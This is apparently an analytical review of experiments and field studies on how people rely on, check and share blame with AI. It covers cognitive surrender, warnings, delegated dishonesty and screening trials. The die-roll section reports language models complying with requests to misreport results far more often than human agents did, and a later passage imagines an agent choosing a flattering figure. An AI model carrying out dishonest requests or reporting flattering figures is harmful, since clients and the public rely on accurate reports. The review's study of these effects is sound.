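In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments on people's reliance on a chatbot. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender", as opposed to using the AI to aid one's own reasoning.

Participants had to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could ask an assistant running on GPT-4o for help. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

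In the first experiment, 359 people worked on puzzles in a laboratory, about a third of them without the assistant. The others opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93% of the time and faulty advice 80% of the time. People without the assistant solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with it solved 71% when it was set to be right and 31% when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles for which they never opened the chat. They also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for people without the assistant.

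The 80% figure exaggerates how much people stopped thinking for themselves. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and the group without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some participants who appeared to follow faulty advice would have given the same answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 31% is better evidence of the harm, because it compares people who had the faulty assistant with people who didn't.

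The second experiment gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. Everyone had the assistant except on one randomly placed puzzle, where the time limit reduced the share of correct answers from 47% to 33%. The limit did not clearly make people more trusting. They followed faulty advice 72% of the time with the limit and 75% without it. The limit also did not change how much the quality of the advice mattered. Among people who used the chat at least twice, those with the limit solved 71% of the puzzles when the assistant was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for those without it. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

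### A bonus and immediate feedback

The third experiment tested a remedy on 450 people recruited online. About half of them earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The others got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected faulty advice after opening the chat | 20% | 42% |
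| Followed correct advice after opening the chat | 88% | 92% |
| Solved the puzzle without the assistant | 42% | 64% |
| Solved it when the assistant was set to be wrong | 31% | 46% |
| Solved it when the assistant was set to be right | 69% | 81% |

People rejected faulty advice at twice the rate, but they did not become suspicious of all advice, since they also followed correct advice slightly more often. Still, people with the bonus and feedback accepted 58% of the faulty advice they asked for.

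The experiment can't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. This matters because a firm can easily pay a bonus but often can't tell staff within seconds whether they were right. Feedback also showed people immediately when the assistant had led them to a wrong answer, which may have made them more alert, as a visible failure did for programmers in the coding experiment. If most of the effect came from feedback, raising the worker's loss from failure would achieve much less than one would expect from the 42% figure.

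The table also shows that the bonus and feedback made people better at the puzzles when they had no assistant. People given both solved 64% of the puzzles alone and 46% with a faulty assistant, a gap of about 19 percentage points. For people given neither, the gap was about 12 points. The difference between the two gaps could be chance, partly because each person did only one puzzle alone. But there is no sign that the bonus and feedback reduced how much a faulty assistant hurt people's performance. They may have worked mainly by making people think harder about puzzles in general.

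Rewards had a similarly partial effect in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments in which the AI advice was usually wrong. Access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, participants asked for advice less often and answered more accurately, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people who had no AI. The analyst might have served her client better by writing that she could not confirm the growth rate, but a bonus for accuracy may not be enough to get people to admit such uncertainty.

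### Warnings

A warning is the easiest remedy to implement. Most chatbots already display a message that they can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such messages in three experiments connected with the University of Deusto in Spain.

Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. Participants practised until they could do this reliably. A simulated AI then labelled 60 pictures as positive or negative. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other 10, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants could see the cells and the label together, so they had enough evidence to overrule it. They then classified 25 more pictures without the AI, to test whether they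 had picked up its mistake.

In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The groups made errors on 13%, 20% and 29%, respectively, of the pictures the AI had mislabelled. The difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant, although Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, and they may be right. The clearest difference was between the group told that 20% were wrong and the group given no figure, and it appeared only in the second half of the AI-assisted pictures.

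The second experiment used a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Among 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the mislabelled pictures, compared with 30% for those who did not. They also repeated the AI's mistake less often after the researchers had switched the AI off.

The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that never had the AI:

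| Group | Errors on the pictures the AI mislabelled | Errors on similar pictures after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI | 4% | 6% |

This time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants made errors about eight times as often as people who never had the AI. They may have recovered better once the AI was off, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not significant either. The task was easy for the group without AI, so difficult pictures can't explain these errors.

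In both groups that used the AI, more than 80% of participants said they had noticed mistakes. Those people estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%, but still failed to recognise many of its errors. The analyst may likewise agree that AI reports contain errors without suspecting the figure on page 19.

Warnings can also make people rely less on good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities in pictures. A permanent disclaimer, highlighting on uncertain words, and hints that didn't state the answer each reduced over-reliance in some conditions. None of the three generally made people better at telling when to rely on the AI, and some participants became more confident after misjudging when to rely on it.

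### Making people give reasons

Another approach is to change the work so that people have to think before they accept what the AI offers. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tried this with students in a data science course at a US university. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. Four were sound, and the rest had deliberate flaws, such as a made-up theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the proposal.

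In the main comparison, 129 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and about half also had to write a reason for each decision. Those who wrote reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for the others. They accepted sound suggestions about as often as the others did (86% against 81%), so they had become more selective, not just more likely to reject suggestions in general.

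Having to click on each suggestion did not help by itself. In a third group, which could accept the whole list at once, 32% of the students did so. Among students who had to decide on each suggestion without giving reasons, 31% still accepted all eight. Analysts whose firm makes them tick a box beside every figure may therefore still do very little checking.

Many students also gave weak reasons for their decisions. They often accepted a flawed suggestion with a remark such as "worth adding", and some copied the same words from one decision to the next. Only 14 students who rejected the made-up theory mentioned that it might be false. More of them objected that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. A student who rejects a fabricated source for those reasons might accept one that supports the argument, as the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* did with quotations that supported his.

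Among students who did not accept every suggestion, the median time for the eight decisions was about five minutes when they wrote reasons and two minutes when they did not, a difference of roughly 22 seconds per suggestion. At that rate, explaining sixty figures in a report would add 22 minutes, which is little compared with the cost of a warehouse but a heavy burden for someone who has to approve sixty reports a day.

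People may also dislike being slowed down. Tao and colleagues built on 2021 experiments in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that delayed the AI's advice or made people ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. A company selling an AI agent therefore has a commercial reason to leave such steps out, and an employer who wants them may have to insist.

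Shaw goes further for people who want to protect their skills or judgement, advising them to form their own answer first and then use AI to challenge it (interview quoted in Dolan, 2026, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*). His experiments did not test this advice. It is easy to follow for a single decision, and the analyst could have estimated the growth in demand before reading the agent's figure. But she could not have written her own thirty-page report first without losing most of the benefit of delegating.

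### How much bad advice still gets through

The results are easier to compare as the share of the AI's bad advice that people accepted:

| Remedy | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus and immediate feedback, on puzzles where people opened the chat | 80% | 58% |
| Written reasons | 65% | 41% |
| General warning, second Deusto experiment | 30% | 17% |
| General warning, third Deusto experiment | 35% | 32% |

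The tasks differed too much for the table to show which remedy works best. The bonus with feedback cut the acceptance of bad advice by a little over a quarter, and written reasons cut it by more than a third. Those are useful improvements for measures that take little money or effort. But if a firm's staff let through 60 wrong figures a year, a reduction of a third would still leave 40.

None of these experiments with generative AI varied whether people would have to answer to someone for what they accepted. Tao and colleagues came closest, but their students worked anonymously and got no grade, so nobody would question the reasons they wrote. Written reasons might work better if a teacher or manager read them. The evidence on accountability itself comes from studies of older automated aids, and it is mixed.

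This makes it hard to predict how well the threat of a court sanction or a lost licence works. Such penalties are far larger than 20 cents, but they are also rare and may come months after the mistake, unlike the incentives in an experiment where people learned the result at once.

The analyst's firm would probably gain little from stating in its handbook that whoever signs a report is responsible for it, since a similar message did not increase checking in Kupfer and colleagues' study. It would do better to have a partner open a few sources from every report and tell the analyst the same day what she missed. She would then know in advance that someone would check her accuracy, and she would get prompt feedback, which people seldom get at work. She would still miss some errors, so a second person should always check the figure the recommendation depends on.

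## Experiments on felt responsibility, blame and dishonesty when AI does the work

Someone who checks an AI's work and misses a mistake may still see it as the AI's mistake. Researchers have asked people how responsible they feel for a bad result, and have asked others how much blame the human deserves. They have also tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. These experiments measured different things and made different comparisons, so their results can seem contradictory at first.

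### Feeling responsible for a drone crash

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible for an accident when an AI has narrowed their choices. In the study, 274 people each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem such as strong wind or a low battery. Participants then had up to seven seconds to pick one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. They could also reject all six, but rarely did.

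One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. In the first nine videos, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out, so people with a single option only had to click it. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

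People with one option felt less responsible for the crash than people in any other group. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly from each other. People with one option also felt less strongly that they had caused or understood the crash. They don't seem to have shifted much of this responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups, and ratings of the AI system differed only between the groups with one and six options.

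The AI improved decisions only in the group with one option, where people had nothing left to decide and felt less responsible. Reducing the options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. Faas and colleagues ask whether requiring human oversight makes sense in such a case, since the human adds little to safety and cannot properly answer for the outcome.

However, nobody in any group could have prevented the final crash. People with six options felt more responsible than people with one, even though they had no more control over it. Their sense of responsibility depended on how much choice they appeared to have, so it is a poor guide to how responsible they were. An employer could exploit this by adding a second button that achieves nothing. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

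The groups also had different histories by the time of the last crash. People with one option had nearly always succeeded by doing what the AI allowed, and then the same approach failed. The others had usually crashed some drones through their own choices, so they had more reason to suspect themselves. The experiment can't separate the effect of having a choice from the effect of having already made mistakes. It was also a simulation with no real consequences, and few participants are likely to have had experience with drones.

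An analyst who could only approve or reject an agent's report would be in much the same position as the people with one option. The consulting analyst could change any figure, so this experiment gives little reason to expect her to feel less responsible.

*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reported that people with one option felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful than people with several, and that the gap widened over the ten rounds. Among people with several options, each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale went with about five more correct decisions per hundred. Feeling autonomous may improve people's choices, but the effect may also run the other way.

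### Instinct and reflection

Some researchers distinguish between judging oneself responsible for a result and having a "sense of agency", the immediate feeling of having caused it. According to *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), people don't instinctively feel agency over the results of commands they give to a computer, but under certain conditions they do judge themselves responsible for those results.

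The weak feeling may have little to do with AI. The paper cites earlier research in which people who gave orders to another person felt agency over what that person did in response, but not always over what happened next. A partner who has a junior write a report may feel the same detachment from the junior's mistakes.

The analyst might therefore sincerely say that the wrong figure doesn't feel like her mistake, but accept that it was when she thinks about how it reached the client. The paper recommends designing systems that prompt people to reflect on what they have asked for, because instinct alone won't make them take responsibility. A firm could do something similar by asking its analysts, before they sign, what they would tell the client if the main figure turned out wrong.

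### Sharing the blame with an AI or a colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that when a team makes a mistake, people assign more of the responsibility to a human whose partner is an AI than to one whose partner is another person.

In four experiments, a total of 1,801 participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications with a partner. The employee was either the participant or someone else, and the partner was either a colleague or an AI system. An internal audit then found that the team had made a mistake, but participants were not told which of them had caused it. Participants used a slider to divide the responsibility between the employee and the partner. The table gives the employee's average share out of 100.

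| Experiment | Whom participants judged | The team's mistake | Partner was an AI | Partner was a person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Someone else | Falsified financial information | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Someone else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
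| 4 | Someone else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper gives the largest difference as 14.2 points in one place, but 13.2 fits its other statistics. The seriousness of the mistake did not significantly change how much responsibility people put on the employee. Those judging a wrong file number assigned about as much as those judging falsified finances.

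Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy, or how free someone seems to be to make their own choices. People see an AI system as working within limits that others have set, so the human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled a decision. In the second experiment, participants also compared the two partners' autonomy on a slider, giving the employee about 70 points out of 100 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was a person. These ratings statistically accounted for 44% of the increase in the employee's responsibility when the partner was an AI (5.3 of 12.2 points).

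That leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. The third experiment found no sign that people took responsibility because the AI threatened their self-worth. In the fourth, participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, for example that it was less able to tell right from wrong, but this did not account for how they divided the responsibility. Autonomy may have had an advantage over these other explanations because participants rated it immediately after responsibility, on the same kind of slider. People who had just put the responsibility slider near the human may have put the autonomy slider there too for consistency.

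### What a slider leaves out

A slider records only shares of responsibility, so if people hold an AI less responsible than they would hold a colleague, the employee's share rises even if they consider the employee as responsible as before. The slider also assumes that responsibility is a fixed total to be divided, which Kiener rejects, and it leaves out the manager who formed the team and the company that sold the AI.

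The AI still received a large share of the responsibility, averaging slightly more than half in the first experiment. Participants who agreed with the philosophers that a tool can't be responsible should have assigned all 100 points to the human.

The averages also hide a good deal of disagreement. Most people divided the responsibility fairly evenly when the partner was a person, but their answers varied much more when it was an AI, so some participants must have put most of the responsibility on the human and others most of it on the machine. A professional whose AI makes a mistake can't count on a client reacting close to the average.

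In the fourth experiment, participants assigned 8 to 10 points less to themselves than to another employee in the same position, whoever the partner was. This difference is about as large as the effect of having an AI as a partner. Neither effect cancelled the other, so Nyilasy and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the AI effect "trumps" people's tendency to excuse themselves.

Accepting blame is also easier when the situation is imaginary, and nobody in these experiments could lose a job or a client. Nyilasy and colleagues cite a less flattering finding from a 2024 article by Dong and Bocian, that people attribute moral responsibility to AI for their own transgressions but not for other people's. All four experiments concerned bank loans, and the researchers did not preregister them by publishing their predictions and planned analysis beforehand. The effect appeared in every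 experiment, so it probably isn't a fluke, but a preregistered replication in another setting would make it more convincing.

The story also differs from the analyst's because the bank employee and the AI were partners, and no one knew who had done what. The analyst had a tool write the report and signed it herself, so a client would have better reasons to hold her responsible than these participants had to hold the employee responsible.

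### The driver and the smart assistant

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) compared a person who has an AI's help with one who doesn't. Its 746 participants read about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car, which has priority, approaches from the right. The driver's car has an AI assistant that communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions varied in whether the assistant was on and whether the driver crashed.

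Participants rated the driver and the assistant separately, from −100 (completely disagree that they were responsible) to 100 (completely agree). A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with an ordinary warning device and described only the version with a crash. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the assistant or device was on.

| | Driver's responsibility | Assistant's or device's responsibility |
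|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | down 28 points | up 47 points |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | down 43 points | up 137 points |
| Ordinary device, crash | down 17 points | down 14 points |

People held the driver less responsible when an AI assistant was helping, and gave the assistant part of the credit or blame, even though they described it as a tool. The effect was the same whether the assistant used voice or vibration, so it did not depend on the assistant sounding human.

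The AI received far more credit than blame. Participants considered it about as responsible as the driver for avoiding a crash, but after a crash they rated the driver 68 points higher. "Blame" may be too strong a word. When the AI was switched off, its average rating after a crash was 143 points below the driver's. The driver's rating could not exceed 100, so the AI's was −43 at most. The active AI was rated 47 points higher than that, which puts it at 4 at most. On average, then, participants did not clearly agree that the active AI was responsible for the crash, though they rejected the idea less firmly than when it was switched off.

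Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with an ordinary tool. They have good evidence that the ordinary device takes on no responsibility, since turning it on did not raise its rating, but weaker evidence that the driver keeps all of it. The driver's rating fell by 17 points with the ordinary device, which they treat as no effect because the drop was not significant in their main statistical model. Yet their uncertainty range for the difference, roughly 6 to 29 points, excludes zero. Perhaps any warning system makes a driver seem a little less responsible.

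*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a study that swapped the roles of a human and an AI in a story about hacking. When the human had a medium degree of agency, participants put more blame on whichever of the two did the hacking. Because the AI carries out delegated work, delegation might reduce the blame on the person who asked for it, though the analyst also signed the report.

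### Radiologists before a mock jury

Jurors have to decide whether a professional took enough care, which is a different question from how to divide responsibility. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and his colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

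The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the story. When the story mentioned no AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when an AI had found it.

Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of the jurors sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise assume AI gets everything right.

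In a follow-up in March 2026, the team varied how the radiologist had worked. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who overruled a correct AI. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice.

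The radiologist missed the bleed both times, so the second look did not help the patient. But negligence depends on the care taken, so the jurors had a sensible reason to treat the two cases differently. The analyst would likewise have a better defence if she had made her own estimate first and then checked the source, even if the source was wrong.

These verdicts also give doctors a reason to agree with an AI against their own judgment. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that if a radiologist disagrees with the AI and is wrong, the disagreement will be used against them. Agreeing with a false alarm is safer for the radiologist but puts the patient through unnecessary tests. Both experiments described patients whom the radiologist had failed, so jurors saw no cases where overruling the AI spared someone an unnecessary procedure.

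### Doctors who accept or reject a treatment

Agreeing with an AI also seems to protect doctors when they choose treatments. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer first studied this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. The researchers included German physicians because judges there rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

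Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. Sorting the average ratings by the dose the patient received makes the AI's influence easier to see:

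| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Agreed with the doctor | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Disagreed with the doctor | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Agreed with the doctor | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Disagreed with the doctor | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, agreeing with the AI raised the doctor's rating by 0.42 points for either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29. A doctor who departed from both the AI and standard care got the lowest rating in all three groups. Some of the differences could be due to chance, including the one between the German public's two ratings for the nonstandard dose. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so even the lowest-rated decision seemed fairly reasonable.

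These findings don't mean that the analyst could avoid blame by pointing to her agent. She had skipped an easy check, while the participants judged a doctor who had considered a recommendation and made a decision, and they had no sign that the doctor had skipped such a check.

### Cheating through a machine

People may also use a machine to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025) with a game in which participants could earn more by lying. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. Reporting the rolls honestly earned 35 cents in total, while reporting a six every time earned 60.

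In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it. Those who used the program gave it instructions in one of three ways. In the second experiment, with 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were almost the same:

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
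|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | Every report matched the roll | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule repeated the roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of training examples | The set with accurate reports | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The accuracy end of the dial | 12% to 16% |

The less explicitly people had to ask for a lie, the more of them cheated. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell themselves that they never asked the machine to lie, which is harder after writing "if the die shows 1, report 6".

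This explanation doesn't account for the fall from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected. People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie and still cheated more than people who reported the rolls themselves. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule in advance than to lie ten times while looking at the die.

Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who set it at random would be "honest" one time in seven, or 14% of the time, which is what the researchers observed, so we can't tell from the percentage alone whether people were greedy or indifferent. A random choice among the three sets of examples would be honest a third of the time, compared with the half that the researchers found.

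Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The dial result also held when they changed the labels. These checks make the general trend more believable, though setting the dial at random would also raise the reported rolls. Some people may also have taken "maximize profit" as permission to cheat, since the researchers had put it on the dial.

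The researchers asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, but found no clear pattern in the answers about moral emotions. So the experiments support the claim that vague instructions lead to more cheating, but they don't establish that people cheated because they felt less responsible.

### Who refuses a dishonest request

The third experiment is closer to office work because participants gave instructions in ordinary language, as people usually do with today's AI agents. The 390 participants reported rolls themselves and also wrote instructions for a human and for a language model. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, while independent readers classified 40% that way. Participants were about as likely to ask the human to cheat as they were to ask the language model.

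The researchers gave the instructions to language models and to 975 people, who could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Almost everyone followed honest instructions. When an instruction called for reporting every roll as a six, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. Many of the people refused and reported the true rolls, even though this cost them money.

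In the fourth experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare it for a 35% tax, which they knew would go to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9% of the income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a statistically reliable but small difference. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Machine agents carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

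Machines can therefore increase cheating even if people don't ask for it more often. Out of 100 requests to cheat fully, human assistants would carry out at most 40 and these models at least 60. Delegating to a machine is also cheaper and quicker than finding a willing accomplice, so people may delegate cheating more often.

The researchers tried adding messages to discourage the models from cheating. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had limited effect on the three newer models in the die-roll task. The most effective message was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A firm can't easily write such a ban for every task, and a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents would refuse. The results for the dial and the other simple programs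 don't depend on a language model.

An analyst who would never tell an agent to falsify a growth figure might still tell it to "make the strongest possible case for building." That instruction resembles turning the dial towards profit, because it leaves the agent to choose how to reach the goal. If the agent then picks a flattering figure, she can say she never asked for it. A junior colleague might have told her that the sources didn't support the case. Telling the agent to report the published growth rate, whatever it is, would remove her excuse and make a misleading result less likely.

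After doing the task themselves and delegating it to both kinds of agent, 74% of participants said they would rather do it themselves next time. Köbis and colleagues suggest always giving people that option, or making it the default. This might help with a short task like reporting die rolls, but less with a long report.

### Why the results can all be true

Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we look at what each experiment compared:

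| Experiment | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | One option or several | How responsible people felt | Less responsible with one option |
| Bank team | An AI partner or a human one | How people divided responsibility | More on the human when the partner was an AI |
| Driver | An AI assistant on or off | Separate ratings of driver and AI | Driver less responsible with the AI on |
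| Mock jurors | The AI found the bleed or missed it | Verdict on the radiologist | Harsher if the AI had found it |
| Die rolls | Reporting oneself or through a machine | What people did | Less honest through a machine |

Only one of the bank and driver experiments compares the AI with a human partner, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Suppose observers would give a person 90 points of responsibility for a mistake made alone, 75 if an AI had helped, and 60 if a colleague had helped. Adding an AI would then reduce the person's responsibility, but replacing a colleague with an AI would increase it. Clients of a consulting firm might hold the signing analyst more responsible after the firm switches from junior staff to AI agents for drafting reports, but hold a consultant who used to write every report alone less responsible once he starts using AI.

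The mock jurors' judgments are also consistent with this. They were judging whether one person had been careful, and an AI's correct answer was evidence of what that person could have noticed. An AI can therefore make a professional look better if it made the same mistake, or worse if it didn't.

The cheating in the die-roll game also does not contradict the bank experiments, in which people accepted a fair share of the blame. People can do something while expecting nobody to ask about it, and still accept responsibility when somebody does. The bank participants were reacting to an audit that had already found a mistake, whereas nobody audited the die rolls.

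None of these experiments followed the same people through a real piece of delegated work from start to finish. To find out whether people who feel less responsible also check less or cheat more, researchers would have to let participants delegate a task with real consequences, record what they asked for and what they checked, and then ask how responsible they felt when an error came to light.

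## Evidence from workplaces, clinics and surveys

Hospitals and software projects already share work with AI, and their records provide evidence from settings where nobody planted the errors. The results are more mixed than the experiments suggest. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers while doing much less scan reading. The evidence that people at work check less or lose skill when they use AI is weaker, because other things usually changed at the same time.

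### A screening programme that delegated part of the reading

In standard breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening or screening supported by AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them to examine.

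| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). But the trial mainly aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did, because the range of plausible results ended at an 18% increase. ecancer reported in January 2026 that interim results had shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload.

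Despite the higher sensitivity, only slightly fewer women went home with a dangerous cancer. The figures in the table imply that screening with AI found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have come to light within two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

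A trial like this tests a whole workflow, so it can't show which part of the workflow made the difference. Several features probably helped:

- **A radiologist still read every mammogram.** The time saved came from second readings. If workload means the number of readings, a 44% cut implies that nearly nine in ten mammograms had only one reader.
- **Second readings went where the risk was highest**, so the extra attention was more likely to find something.
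- **The AI's marks were easy to check**, because an expert could look at the marked spot and judge it.
- **Someone counted the misses.** Interval cancers are the silent defects of screening, and the researchers followed the women for long enough to find them.

The consulting analyst's firm did almost the opposite of the screening programme by letting the first careful reading disappear. To copy the programme, it would keep one careful reading of every report, add a second where the most money was at stake, and check after a year or two which recommendations had rested on wrong figures.

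The trial's result is compatible with the planted-error experiments, in which expert readers missed more cancers when the AI had failed to flag them. The trial measured only the net effect on the number of cancers found, and AI may cause radiologists to miss a few cancers they would have found alone while helping them find a larger number they would have missed.

### When doctors work without the AI again

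The mammography trial didn't test how well the radiologists would read with the AI switched off. A study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, comes closer to testing this. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that points out polyps, and from then on the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off.

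The researchers compared adenoma detection rates in the roughly three months before and after the change. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

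The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the AI left doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they had to decide without it, but they did not measure any of these.

The Polish doctors' detection rate with the AI on is a reason to doubt that explanation. They found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than before they got it, whereas AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7% in a review of 44 randomised trials cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Their lower rate would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

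The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 rather than 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. However, the later group also included more men, who have more adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Zhou adds that the study lacked data on how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

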